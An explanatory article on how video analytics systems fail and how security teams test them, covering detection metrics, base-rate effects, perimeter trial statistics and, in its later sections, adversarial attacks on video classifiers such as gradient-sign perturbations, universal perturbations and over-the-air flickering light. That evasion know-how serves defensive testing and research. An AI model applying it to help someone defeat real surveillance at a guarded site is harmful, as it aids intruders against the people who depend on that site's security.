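# How video analytics systems fail on unusual scenes, staged behaviour and adversarial inputs, and how security teams test them

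## What a video analytics system does and how its errors are counted

Video analytics software interprets camera footage and raises alerts or records events. Railways, prisons, schools, power stations and shops use it, mainly because a site can have hundreds of cameras and only two or three people in the control room. An alert might report a person inside a fence line, a bag left on a platform, a car parked in a no-stopping area, or a drawn gun. Early products compared each image with the ones before it and reacted to changes. Most current products use neural networks trained on labelled footage to recognise objects such as people and vehicles. The newest also include a vision-language model, which takes video and text as input and answers in text.

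All of these systems miss some events and raise some false alerts. These errors become more common when a scene differs from the training footage, when people move in ways the footage did not contain, and when someone designs an input to cause a mistake. How much an error matters depends on where in the system it arises and how rare the real events are.

### One intruder, from the lens to the patrol

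Suppose a man climbs the perimeter fence of a waterworks at two in the morning and crosses the strip of bare ground behind it. Security engineers call this strip a sterile zone because nobody should be there. Monitoring it is about the easiest job in video analytics, since any person in the zone should trigger an alert.

The camera has to capture a person at a usable size. For a human operator, the minimum is 10% of screen height, according to *CCTV for CNI Perimeter Security* (2017), guidance for critical national infrastructure sites from Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure. If one monitor shows four cameras, the minimum is 20%, because each picture is half as tall. A camera that operators can swivel and zoom may still be pointing at whatever they last looked at. Compression then discards fine detail, such as a dark figure against dark ground. Some recorders compress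 old footage again to save space, so a picture that was clear on the night may be poor evidence a month later.

The next stage is the detector, a model that draws boxes around objects such as people in a single frame and gives each box a confidence score. An installer sets a threshold, say 0.5, and the software ignores any box below it. The man, half hidden by a post in the rain, might score 0.4, while a fox close to the lens might score 0.6.

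A tracker links the boxes across frames into one path per person or object. It can continue a path across a short gap, so a miss in one frame may have little practical effect, as *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) argues. But trackers also add errors. A tracker may split the man's route into two paths, or swap his identity with that of a guard who walks past him. After either error, any rule that counts how long he has been there starts again from zero.

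The rule turns a path into an event. In a sterile zone, the rule is met when a path labelled "person" enters an area that the installer drew on the image. The International Electrotechnical Commission's test standard, *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026), separates core capabilities, such as classifying an object or its direction of travel, from complex ones, such as detecting loitering or an abandoned bag, which combine several core ones. Instead of a rule, some products use a behaviour classifier, a network that learns from examples to label movements like climbing or falling. This step can fail if the installer draws the area a metre short, or if a climb looks unlike the classifier's examples.

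If all goes well, an alert reaches the operator, who has to judge it. CPNI recommends that the screen automatically show the five seconds before the alarm and the ten seconds after it. Without that replay, the operator may open the live view, see empty grass and close the alert. Even if the operator sends a patrol, it will arrive too late if it takes ten minutes and the intruder needs only four.

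*Performance Tests of Physical Security Technologies* (2010), a testing outline from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, gives a formula for part of this chain. It calculates the probability of detection by multiplying the probabilities that the sensor responds, that the signal arrives, and that somebody assesses it correctly. With invented values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.90, the result is about 0.85, well below the sensor's 0.95. The probabilities also depend on conditions. Rain lowers those for both sensing and assessment, so a result from dry nights is a poor guide to performance in rain.

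### Four causes of failure

Conditions can change while the people and events stay the same. Rain can streak the picture, or a storm can turn the camera a few degrees so that the alarm area covers the road outside. A hedge that grows every summer changes the scene even if nobody touches the camera. *Surveillance and video analytics* (van Rest, 2015) lists cover, light, the number of objects, distance, camera orientation and compression among the factors that affect performance. Russell combined radar with video in *Deliberate Motion Analytics Fused Radar and Video Test Results* to distinguish intruders from weather and foliage, which are persistent sources of unwanted alarms.

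Detectors can also fail on objects or events that were missing from their training footage. Some of the British government's test footage, for example, shows swimmers and kayaks approaching a jetty. A detector trained to recognise people from fence footage has had no example of a head and one arm above water. It may draw no box around the swimmer, or draw a high-confidence one around a buoy. Researchers use the term "out-of-distribution input" for footage that differs from the training data in scene, conditions, objects or behaviour.

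Staged behaviour means actions that people perform in front of a camera to defeat or test the system. An intruder who is patient but knows nothing about machine learning can crawl, or move so slowly that software that detects change registers very little.

The remaining cause does require such knowledge. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term "evasion attack" for an attack that modifies the input to a trained model so that its output changes. The usual method is optimisation, in which a program alters an image step by step, each time in the direction that lowers the model's score for the correct answer. An adversarial patch is an image computed in this way against a detector, then printed so that it can be shown to a real camera.

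The categories overlap, since a man rolling along the ground may be both staging his behaviour and doing something new to the detector. They are worth separating because a team can measure how often rain and foxes appear over a season, whereas an intruder chooses the night and the method. Breaking into the camera or its network is a separate problem of ordinary cybersecurity, which Costin reviews in *Security of CCTV and Video Surveillance Systems*.

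### Detection rate, precision and false alarms

Testers must define a correct alert before they can count errors. The British Home Office did this in *The i-LIDS User Guide* (2011) for a library of test footage that it used to assess commercial products. In its sterile-zone footage, a "fence attack" began when a person was present in the detection zone, and the system then had ten seconds to report it. An alarm inside that window was a true positive, no alarm inside it was a false negative, and an alarm at any other time was a false positive. An alarm in the eleventh second therefore counted as both a false negative and a false positive.

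The main measures follow from these counts. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of real events for which the system raises an alert. Precision is the share of alerts that correspond to a real event. If a system detects 45 of 50 intrusions and also raises 30 false alerts, its detection rate is 90% and its precision is 60%, because 45 of its 75 alerts were correct. The false alarm rate is the number of false alerts per camera per hour or day. Alarm engineers often call an alert with a real but harmless cause, such as a rabbit, a "nuisance alarm", but the Home Office's definition counted it as a false positive.

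The Home Office combined detection rate *r* and precision *p* into one score:

F1 = (α + 1)rp / (r + αp)

The number α sets how much detection counts relative to precision. The Home Office used 0.65 for live alerts in the sterile zone, because each false alarm interrupts somebody. It used 75 for systems that only trigger a recording for later review, so false alarms barely lower their score. The system with 90% detection and 60% precision scores 0.69 for live alerts and 0.89 for recording. Makers needed a score of 0.7 to apply for a trial, so this system would have narrowly missed the threshold for live alerts but passed comfortably for recording.

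All these figures also depend on the threshold. If an installer lowers it, the system detects more intruders but also wrongly flags more foxes. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off. For every possible threshold, it plots the detection rate against the false positive rate, here meaning the share of harmless clips that the system wrongly flags. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen clip of a real event scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Researchers like AUC because it doesn't require them to choose a threshold, but a control room has to choose one, and it can usually use only the far left edge of the curve, where false positives are very rare.

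### Why a good detector can produce mostly false alerts

To illustrate the effect of rarity, suppose a large site has 200 cameras and one real intrusion a week. Its system detects 95% of intrusions, and each camera produces one false alert every ten days, a rate most buyers would find very acceptable.

In a week, the system raises on average 0.95 true alerts and 200 × 7 × 0.1 = 140 false ones. Precision is therefore 0.95/140.95, or about 0.7%, which means roughly 1 alert in 148 is real.

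| Version of the invented system | True alerts per week | False alerts per week | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.95 | 140 | 0.7% |
| Catches every intruder | 1 | 140 | 0.7% |
| One-tenth of the false alarms | 0.95 | 14 | 6.4% |
| One false alarm per camera in about four years | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% |

Even perfect detection barely helps, because nothing happens in so much of the footage. Each camera produces 8,640 ten-second clips a day. At one false alert per camera every ten days, the system wrongly flags only 1 harmless clip in 86,400, yet false alerts still far outnumber real ones. On a ROC curve, that operating point is too close to the left edge to distinguish from zero, and two systems with the same AUC can differ there by a factor of a hundred.

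In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins. He concluded that, on reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in such a system's performance. The base-rate fallacy is the common error of judging an alarm by the quality of the detector and forgetting the base rate, which is how often the event occurs.

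Burglar alarms show the same pattern in practice. Seattle's emergency centre received about 13,000 burglary calls from alarm companies in 2023, and fewer than 4% involved a confirmed crime that led to an arrest or a report, according to the Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms*. Staff or owners had tripped most of the sensors. The police now respond to such calls when there is evidence, such as video, of a crime in progress.

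Low precision does not make a system useless. The invented site gets 20 false alerts a day, and if an operator can dismiss each in half a minute, that is ten minutes' work. Sending a patrol to each would take much longer. A less visible problem is that after 147 alerts caused by foxes and shadows, the operator expects the next one to be false too. CPNI warns that large numbers of false alarms lead to complacency, and that operators then ignore true ones.

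Precision measured in a test also does not apply to a real site. The Home Office had people act out intrusions for its footage, so intrusions were far more common there than at any real fence. A product with 60% precision on those clips could have 1% precision at the waterworks, even if it detected intrusions and avoided false alarms equally well in both places.

### Threat models, and three ways to test

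Averages are less useful against a deliberate attacker, and testers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The man at the waterworks wants to cross unseen and can change his clothes and gait, but not the software. Another attacker might want to trigger many false alerts so that the control room stops paying attention.

NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the model's design and training data. In a black-box attack, he knows little or nothing about how the system works internally, though he may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and explains that researchers study white-box attacks to understand the worst case. An intruder facing a fence camera may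 have even less access than a black-box attack assumes, because he sees no confidence scores and may learn of an alert only when a guard arrives. A maintenance contractor may have much more access.

Recorded clips are the cheapest way to test, and the only one that gives every product exactly the same events. The Home Office kept one set of footage private, so that makers could not tune their products to it. It did let them tune to the camera views, of which the sterile-zone scenario had two. A pass therefore showed that a product could handle new events in familiar views. It was weak evidence about a third view with a hedge in it. Each set also ran to only about 24 hours, which is short for counting false alarms. A system that raises none in 24 hours of typical footage could still, at the usual 95% confidence, average up to three a day per camera. (The Home Office stopped distributing the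 clips in November 2014.)

Tests with actors on site include the real camera, lighting, network and staff. The Sandia outline includes a plan in which small and large people walk or crawl past two sensor units along 36 lines, at up to one foot per second, for a total of 2,268 passes. A site team can learn something from far fewer passes. If the system detects 30 intrusions out of 30, the team can be 95% confident that the true detection rate is at least 90%, since a system with a rate of exactly 90% would detect all 30 only about 4% of the time. This result applies only to similar intrusions in similar weather. The team has to measure the false alarm rate separately, by leaving the system running for weeks and counting the false alarms.

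An adaptive opponent designs each attempt with knowledge of the defences in place, so a system's average detection rate no longer predicts how often it will catch them. The Home Office's sterile-zone footage covers nine ways of moving, from running to a log roll. A system that always catches eight of these and never the ninth would score 89% on a test with equal numbers of each, but it would never detect an intruder who has found out which one it misses and uses it. Security teams testing against such an opponent therefore look for a single method that works repeatedly, and assess how hard it is for an attacker to find.

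Red teaming is the organised form of that search, in which authorised testers act as adversaries to find failures before real adversaries do. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the colour to a Prussian war game of 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy. They argue that AI red teams now concentrate on the model and neglect the people and procedures around it. This neglect matters in video analytics because of the distraction attacks that CPNI describes, in which an intruder gets the operator to swing a camera away from the place where the real attempt will happen. The detector can be faultless throughout, so a team that tested only the detector would not find the problem.

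## Rule-based analytics and the first staged tests, to 2012

Security engineers were staging intrusions in front of cameras in the 1980s. The software of that period measured changes in the picture, and an installer's rules determined which changes raised an alarm. Most of its failures occurred because it could not recognise a person. A cloud shadow, for example, changes far more of the picture than an intruder does.

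### Finding what has changed

The simplest method, background subtraction, compares each frame with a stored picture of the empty scene and marks every pixel that differs by more than a set amount. It works in a corridor with constant lighting, but outdoors the stored picture is soon out of date. Averaging recent frames helps with gradual changes in the light but fails where a branch waves against the sky, because the average of leaf and sky matches neither.

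Stauffer and Grimson (1999), in *Adaptive background mixture models for real-time tracking*, got round this by letting each pixel have several background colours at once. They modelled the recent values of a pixel as a mixture of K Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, with K between 3 and 5. The probability of seeing the value X at time t is

P(X_t) = Σ ω_i η(X_t; μ_i, σ_i), summed over i = 1 to K

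Here η is the Gaussian density, μ is a distribution's mean colour, σ is its standard deviation, and the weight ω is roughly the share of recent frames that the distribution accounts for. One distribution might represent a leaf and another the sky.

When a new frame arrives, the software looks for a distribution whose mean lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the pixel's new value. It then updates all the weights:

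ω_k,t = (1 − α) ω_k,t−1 + α M_k,t

M is 1 for the distribution that matched and 0 for the others. The learning rate α (unrelated to the α in the Home Office's score) sets how fast the model forgets. The matching distribution also moves towards the new value:

μ_t = (1 − ρ) μ_t−1 + ρ X_t

σ²_t = (1 − ρ) σ²_t−1 + ρ (X_t − μ_t)²

where ρ = α η(X_t; μ, σ). If nothing matches, a new distribution centred on the new value replaces the least probable one, with a large variance and a small weight.

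To decide which distributions are background, the software ranks them by ω/σ, which puts frequent and steady colours at the top. It accepts them in order until their weights add up to more than a threshold T. A pixel that matches none of the accepted distributions is foreground. The software joins neighbouring foreground pixels into regions, which it tracks from frame to frame.

Stauffer and Grimson's system was an advance. It ran almost continuously for 16 months, through rain and snow. In one ten-minute stretch it tracked all 33 cars and 34 people that entered the scene, although it twice tracked two people walking in contact as one person.

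However, α is hard to choose. Suppose one background colour has a weight of almost 1 at some pixel, and then somebody puts a bag there. The old colour's weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − α in every frame. Once it falls below T, after ln T / ln(1 − α) frames, the software treats the bag as background and stops detecting it. With illustrative values of α = 0.001 and T = 0.7, at 12 frames a second, that takes 357 frames, or about 30 seconds. Dividing α by ten would keep the bag detectable for about five minutes. But the same calculation applies to ground that a cloud has just darkened, so the shadow would also count as a foreground object for about five minutes.

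Power and Schoonees (2002) complained in *Understanding Background Mixture Models for Foreground Segmentation* that the original papers gave too little information for others to reproduce the method easily, and supplied values for all the parameters. Without that information, two products could use nominally the same algorithm and respond quite differently to the same bag.

### From moving regions to alarms

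A size filter discards regions that are too small or too large to be a person. It has to allow for distance. If the camera's view is 50 feet wide at the near end of a fence line and 100 feet wide at the far end, a person at the far end looks half as tall and covers a quarter as many pixels. Installers therefore mark objects of known height at several places in the image, and the software interpolates the expected size in between. A crawling man still has a much smaller outline than a standing one, and a filter loose enough to let him through will also let through some animals.

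A tripwire is a line that the installer draws on the image, say from point A to point B. For a tracked region at point P, the software calculates

(B_x − A_x)(P_y − A_y) − (B_y − A_y)(P_x − A_x)

This number is positive on one side of the line and negative on the other. If its sign changes as the region passes between A and B, the region has crossed the line, and the direction of the change shows which way it was going. Tracking is the weak point, because if the tracker loses a man just before the line and starts a new path for him just after it, neither path crosses the line.

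A dwell timer measures how long a region has stayed in an area. The Home Office defined an abandoned bag as one whose owner had left the detection area more than sixty seconds earlier and had not returned. The software has to link the bag to a person, detect that the person has left, and keep tracking the bag for the full minute. The background model in the example above would have absorbed the bag after thirty seconds, so a product needs a separate way to track stationary objects.

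### Clouds, headlights and shaking cameras

*Field Evaluation of New Exterior Video Motion Detection Systems* (Malone, 1989) reports tests of products from four makers at Sandia's outdoor site in New Mexico. These systems were older than the mixture model and detected brightness changes in small cells of the image. Some filtered by size or speed, some required movement through several cells in a row, and most had a "global" filter that suppressed changes across the whole scene.

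Testers in camouflage walked, ran and crawled across a strip between two fences. The hardest case was a man crawling at dusk with his head towards the camera, because his outline was small and he cast no strong shadow. Malone adjusted each system until it detected every crossing, including those in these conditions, then left it running to find out what else would trigger an alarm.

For one system, the slow shadows of fixed objects at sunrise and sunset caused 42% of daytime alarms at the fence, and cloud shadows caused another 33%. For a different system, vehicles caused 39% of the alarms at night, mostly because their headlights swept into the zone from outside. In an earlier round of tests, wind had shaken the camera and made uneven ground seem to move, but a sturdier mount fixed this. When a cloud shadow entered the scene, the lens's automatic iris opened to compensate. This made the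 ground still in sunlight look brighter, and one system raised alarms there.

The filters that removed such alarms also removed some intruders. Malone replayed tapes of crossings made while cloud shadows were moving through the scene, and the systems with global filters detected fewer of them. Detection fell most for runners and crawlers. To stop the slow-shadow alarms, Malone also set one system to ignore anything that crossed the view at less than 1.3 inches a second. American nuclear regulators later defined a test crawl as a movement of about one inch a second, which this filter would have ignored.

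The mixture model dealt with several of these problems. It could learn a swaying branch as two colours, and it followed gradual changes of light. Stauffer and Grimson acknowledged that it still had trouble with floodlights coming on, windy days with broken cloud, long shadows, and objects that overlap in the image. They left shadows attached to the people who cast them, because removing the shadows risked cropping dark objects. As a result, a shadow can cross a tripwire before the person does. A shaking camera is also a problem for any model that treats pixels separately, because a shift of one or two pixels gives every pixel beside an edge its neighbour's colour. When irregular gusts cause the shaking, the model has no stable pattern to learn.

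In the mid-1990s, Ringler and Hoover put thirteen commercial video motion detectors through a harder test at Sandia, reported in *Evaluation of Commercially Available Exterior Digital VMDs*. The detection zone ended 568 feet from the camera. Intruders moved at speeds from a crawl of 0.15 metres a second to a run of 5 metres a second, and the smallest target had a cross-section of one square foot. The aim was a 90% detection rate, with 95% confidence, and fewer than ten false or nuisance alarms in 24 hours on a clear day. When nuisance alarms were counted over 50 days, all the systems had some trouble, particularly with clouds. Settings sensitive enough to detect small targets at the far end of the zone produced high nuisance alarm rates, and shorter zones gave better results. Ringler and Hoover also noted that even if a detector picked up a man in fog or deep shadow, the operator would probably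 dismiss the alarm because nothing would be visible on the screen.

Both evaluations advised high-security sites not to rely on video motion detection alone. Combining it with a fence sensor can help because the two have different sources of nuisance alarms, such as clouds for video and wind rattling the fence for the fence sensor. Sandia is still working on such combinations. Sandia National Laboratories (2025) reported that its sensor-fusion algorithm improved detection and reduced nuisance alarms in five of six test settings, all except a water intake.

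### Walking, crawling and counting misses

Perimeter engineers had long tested microwave beams, buried cables and taut wires by sending people through them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997) set out this practice for nuclear sites. In the guide, guards use cameras mainly to see what caused an alarm. The alarm system itself should detect anyone weighing at least 35 kg who runs, walks, crawls, jumps or rolls through the perimeter. It should produce at most one false alarm and one nuisance alarm per zone per day, compared with Sandia's limit of ten for video.

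Under one of the guide's two test options, a guard crosses every segment of the perimeter once a week to check that the alarm works. At least twice a year, testers run a much more demanding test. They find the weakest spot in each segment and the approach most likely to succeed there, possibly in bad weather, and make 30 attempts using all the applicable approaches. If they cannot try each approach equally often, they favour the one that is hardest to detect. They test the segments in random order so that no segment looks better protected just because it is always tested in the morning, when a sensor may be slightly more sensitive.

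The number 30 comes from a short calculation. Suppose the true detection rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of detecting all n intrusions is then pⁿ. If p is low, an unbroken run of detections is unlikely, so a tester can rule out every value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The lowest value that survives satisfies pⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 0.05^(1/n)

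This is the 95% lower confidence bound on the detection rate.

| Trials, all detected | 95% lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74.1% |
| 29 | 90.2% |
| 59 | 95.0% |
| 299 | 99.0% |

Twenty-nine clean trials support a claim of 90%, and 59 support 95%. For large n, the bound is close to 1 − 3/n.

The guide lets testers continue after a miss, and accepts 39 detections out of 40 or 48 out of 50. These allowances are slightly too generous for 95% confidence, which requires that a system with a true detection rate of exactly 90% pass no more than 5% of the time. Such a system would detect at least 39 of 40 intrusions about 8% of the time, and at least 48 of 50 about 11% of the time. Testers would need 46 trials to allow one miss, and 61 to allow two.

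The assumption that testers most easily break is that trials are independent. If one man crawls across the same spot 30 times in one afternoon, the light and ground are the same in every trial. Cloud cover could change all 30 results together, so they provide much less evidence than 30 independent trials. The guide's other test option is better in this respect because testers make one difficult attempt on each segment every week, which gives about 50 results per segment over a year of changing weather.

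The trials must also represent the intrusions that the claim covers. If testers divide 30 attempts equally among running, walking, crawling, jumping and rolling, they make only six of each, and detecting all six rolls supports a detection rate of only 61% for rolling. The 90% figure applies to an intruder who picks one of the five at random, but the same guide tells plants to presume that adversaries are determined and knowledgeable. This is a good reason for the guide's emphasis on the weakest spot and the hardest approach, since a 90% result there should hold for easier crossings too. The regulator's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* has since called the 1997 version technically out of date, and a 2023 draft revision, also titled *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems*, is meant to clarify the tests.

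### The Home Office's recorded intruders

No two live tests are exactly alike, which makes it hard to compare products. From 2006, the Home Office addressed this with i-LIDS, the library of recorded footage whose scoring the previous section described. Four scenarios used fixed cameras: bags on an underground platform, cars in no-parking zones, people going through a doorway, and people in a sterile zone. Later additions covered thermal and infrared cameras, as well as tracking one chosen person across five airport cameras.

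Actors performed events in some sequences, and the other sequences showed only ordinary activity. The footage also included common causes of false alarms. The index to the sterile-zone clips lists foxes, rabbits, bats, insects on the camera, flickering lights, shadows through the fence, and cameras switching from colour to monochrome. The Home Office's brochure, *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems*, described the footage as accurately representing real operating conditions. This description fit the weather and wildlife, but not the frequency of people climbing fences.

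Parts of the scoring allowed for how the software worked. The Home Office ignored the first five minutes of each sequence, which gave background models time to settle. Repeated alarms within the ten-second window counted once, and testers logged at most one false alarm every five seconds. If two events happened together, the system had to raise two alarms, but it did not have to classify them.

The F1 score is easier to interpret when turned upside down:

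1/F1 = (1/p + α/r) / (α + 1)

The score is a weighted harmonic mean of precision p and detection rate r, in which the detection rate has a weight of α/(α + 1). For live alerts in the sterile zone, α was 0.65, which gave the detection rate a weight of 39%. For abandoned bags, α was 0.35 and the weight was 26%, so false alarms mattered even more.

The choice of α could reverse a ranking. Suppose one invented system detects 40% of parked cars with 80% precision, and another detects 80% with 40% precision. For live alerts, where α was 0.55, the first scores 0.59 and the second 0.49, so the system that misses most of the cars ranks higher. For recording, where α was 60, the first scores 0.40 and the second 0.79. A council enforcing parking rules would probably agree with the live ranking, but a site worried about car bombs probably would not, because a missed car could contain one.

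A maker first measured its product on the public test footage and reported the result. If the Home Office accepted the application, the maker tuned the product, with a separate channel for each camera view, and lent it for testing on the private footage. Products that scored well enough went into a catalogue of approved equipment for government and critical infrastructure buyers, and the best could carry the i-LIDS logo. The Home Office kept the pass marks secret, saying only that they were considerably higher than the 0.7 needed to apply.

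Approval covered one scenario in one role, either live alerts or recording. The product had the advantage of familiar camera views and settings chosen by its maker, which an ordinary installer might not match. Nobody in the trial was looking for a way to beat it. After the Home Office stopped distributing the footage, the testing organisation BRE continued to offer the sterile-zone evaluations.

### The Bosch drill

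At the 2008 ASIS security show in Atlanta, Bosch, which makes cameras with built-in analytics, invited visitors to take a power drill from in front of one of its cameras without setting off the alarm. More than 2,300 people tried, some hiding behind umbrellas, sheets of paper or Bosch's own staff. According to the company, the camera caught all of them. The next year Bosch built a small American football field at another show, ISC West. In its announcement, *Intelligent Video Analysis (IVA) challenge*, it promised a table saw to anyone who reached the end zone undetected. By the company's count, 1,870 people tried and none succeeded.

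*The Key Challenge for Video Analytics*, from the surveillance research publication IPVM, called the drill challenge worthless for judging the quality of a product. It argued that any decent prototype can catch a thief in a controlled scene, and that the hard part is ignoring the sun, wind, rain, birds and trees. It calculated that five false alerts a day, at a dollar each to check, would cost more than $1,800 a year per camera, or about $10,000 over five years. IPVM reported that dozens or even hundreds of false alerts a day had been common in real installations.

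By the formula above, the challenge's 2,300 detections without a miss put the lower bound on the detection rate at 99.87%, but only for one camera on a steady mount, watching one known object under exhibition lighting. Bosch also published no false alarm figures. A crude motion detector at maximum sensitivity would have caught every visitor too, and would have been useless at the waterworks. IPVM was right about the main point, and the rarity of real intrusions strengthens it.

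IPVM went too far in calling detection easy. Malone's crawlers were hard to detect even in a nearly featureless strip of ground. In *CCTV Test*, a later indoor comparison by the trade magazine Benchmark, testers left and removed objects in an office store. A Bosch camera missed nothing, and switching the lights did not cause false alarms. One rival product detected about 90% of removals. Another detected about 70% with a general view of the room, and 85% after the testers zoomed in on the shelves. Benchmark did not report the number of attempts, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that some commercial products would have failed a fair number of drills.

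The visitors with umbrellas also made up their own methods in the hope of winning, whereas the i-LIDS actors followed a script. Each visitor had little time, though, and did not know how the software worked.

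## Perturbed video files and printed patches, 2014 to 2022

The visitors who tried to take Bosch's drill had to guess what might fool the camera, but from about 2014 researchers studied attackers who could calculate it. Neural networks were starting to replace hand-set rules, and anyone with a copy of a network can calculate how a slight change to any pixel would affect its output. The early attacks altered image files. Researchers then extended them to video, and later printed the patterns on cardboard and clothing to see whether they still worked in front of a camera.

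### Adversarial examples as an optimisation problem

Suppose a classifier f gives an image x its correct label y. An adversarial example is a slightly altered image x + δ that the classifier gets wrong:

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The bound ε keeps the change small. Without it, the attacker could substitute a different picture. The experiments on video files described below mostly use bounds of 8 or 10 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

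To find δ, the attacker uses the loss L, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the network alone and adjusts the image to raise it. For a small change, the loss is nearly linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ g_i δ_i

Here g_i is the gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as pixel value i rises. Each δ_i must lie between −ε and ε, so the sum is largest when every δ_i has the full size ε and the same sign as its gradient. This gives the one-step attack that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014, the fast gradient sign method:

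x′ = x + ε sign(g)

A clip of 16 colour frames, each 112 pixels square, contains 602,112 values. If each value changes by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the model's loss, the loss rises by about ε Σ|g_i|, where g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to value i. Adding up so many small contributions helps to explain why invisible changes can have large effects.

Networks are not really linear, so the gradient changes as the image does. An iterated attack therefore takes many smaller steps of size a and recalculates the gradient each time:

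x_k+1 = Clip(x_k + a sign(g(x_k)))

The Clip function keeps every value within ε of the original. Researchers call this iterated method projected gradient descent. *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack* (2019) describes the clipping as a projection into a ball of radius ε centred on the original data. The iterated attack is usually stronger than the single step, but both need the gradient, which requires white-box access to the model or to a good substitute for it.

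### What live video adds

Li, Song and colleagues (2018) examined attacks on live streams in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*. Unlike someone altering a finished photograph, the attacker cannot know what the next frame will show and has no time to run an optimisation on it. He therefore has to prepare a universal perturbation, one that works on footage he has never seen.

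An attacker cannot know where the classifier will begin each clip. Li and colleagues tested attacks on C3D, a network that recognises actions from clips of 16 consecutive frames. The most effective perturbation for a frame depends on the frame's position in the clip. When they calculated perturbations for the same frame as the fifth of one clip and the ninth of another, the two had an average correlation of only 0.39, where 1 would mean the same pattern. An attack prepared for one starting point therefore weakened when the classifier started at another.

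Li and colleagues solved this by training a generator, a second network that produces the perturbation, to make one that still works after any cyclic shift. If p_o is the perturbation shifted by o frames, and Q is the probability that C3D gives to the correct label, the generator minimises

λ Σ −log[1 − Q(x + p_o)] over clips of the target action, plus Σ −log Q(x + p_o) over all other clips

The first term falls as C3D stops recognising the action that the attacker wants to hide. The second falls as C3D classifies the other actions correctly, and λ sets their relative weight. A universal perturbation trained without the second term hid the target action in 84% of clips, but C3D recognised only 45% of the other clips correctly. Staff would probably notice if the software suddenly reported many people performing rare actions. When the clips were aligned, a perturbation trained with the second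 term also hid the target action in 84% of clips, and C3D recognised 88% of the others correctly.

The main dataset was UCF-101, which contains 13,320 YouTube videos of 101 kinds of action, and the action to hide was applying lipstick. Averaged over all alignments, the perturbation trained with shifts succeeded on 84% of target clips, compared with 68% for the one trained without them. On Jester, a dataset of hand gestures, the figures for sliding a hand to the right were 85% and 52%. Shaking hands was harder to hide, with a success rate of 79%, because no other gesture has a similar movement.

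In UCF-101, adding the same still pattern to every frame worked about as well against C3D as adding a sequence of 16 different patterns, which suggests that C3D depended little on motion in that dataset. For shaking hands, where movement matters more, the still pattern's success rate fell to 71%.

### Flickering light

All the attacks described so far require somebody to alter the video between the camera and the classifier. Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, looked for an attack that could work through the camera lens. Their perturbation adds a single colour offset to all the pixels in each frame, as a change in the lighting would. I3D, their main target, takes 90 frames at a time, so the perturbation has 270 values, one each for red, green and blue in every frame. A perturbation that could alter each pixel separately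 would have 13.5 million.

With so few values, the flicker may have to be strong, and a viewer may see it. The optimisation therefore minimises

λ[β₁D₁(δ) + β₂D₂(δ)] + the average of ℓ over the training videos

The classification loss ℓ reaches zero once a wrong label's score exceeds the right one's by a chosen margin. D₁ measures the average size of the offsets, and D₂ measures how abruptly they change from frame to frame. Reducing one can increase the other. For one video of juggling, Pony and colleagues made a perturbation averaging 3% of the brightness range and a smoother one averaging 7%. The larger one was less noticeable, so average size is a poor guide to whether an operator would see an attack.

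The tests used Kinetics-400, a collection of clips of 400 human actions, and left out videos that I3D already got wrong. A flicker made for one video always fooled I3D, with an average size of about 1%. A universal flicker fooled it on 93% of videos, but needed an average size of 15.5%. When the flicker could start at any point in the clip, as it would have to in a real room, it fooled I3D on 83% of videos.

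Random flicker also caused many errors. With each offset limited to 20% of the brightness range, the optimised flicker fooled I3D on 93% of videos, random jumps between its extreme values on 48%, and the same offsets in shuffled order on 42%. Any strong flicker could therefore account for about half of the 93%. In a test of transfer, where an attack is used on a model other than the one it was computed for, flicker computed on R(2+1)D fooled R3D on 75% of videos, but shuffled offsets fooled R3D on 58%. The random results may be more useful to a security team, since a faulty lamp could cause similar errors without an attacker.

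Pony and colleagues also filmed a person in a room while a colour-changing bulb played the pattern. In one example, I3D labelled ironing as drawing while the light flickered, and recovered once its 90-frame buffer had refilled with normal footage. They gave no success rate for these demonstrations. People in the room could see the universal pattern. An attacker would need full knowledge of the model to compute it, and control of a light bright enough to affect the whole scene, which would be much harder to arrange at the waterworks than in a small room.

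### Attacks on a model the attacker has never seen

An attacker without access to a model can try to learn about it by submitting videos and observing the outputs. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019) used this method to make models give a chosen wrong label. Their success rates were above 93%, but they needed roughly 34,000 to 84,000 queries. Someone attacking an online service could feasibly submit that many, but an intruder at a fence could not.

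The alternative is to compute the attack on a surrogate, a public model that the attacker does have, and hope that it transfers. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems*, designed an attack called U3D for this purpose. Its perturbations are patterned noise of the kind that computer-graphics programs use to draw textures, which a handful of settings s controls. Xie and colleagues chose the settings to maximise

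E_v,τ [ Σ_d ‖F_d(v) − F_d(v + ξ_τ)‖ ], with |ξ| ≤ 8

F_d(v) is the surrogate's internal representation of video v at layer d, after rescaling, and ξ_τ is the noise shifted in time by τ frames. Averaging over τ accounts for unknown clip boundaries, as the cyclic shifts did for Li and colleagues. The objective targets the intermediate layers rather than the final label because different networks tend to learn similar features there, which makes the attack more likely to transfer.

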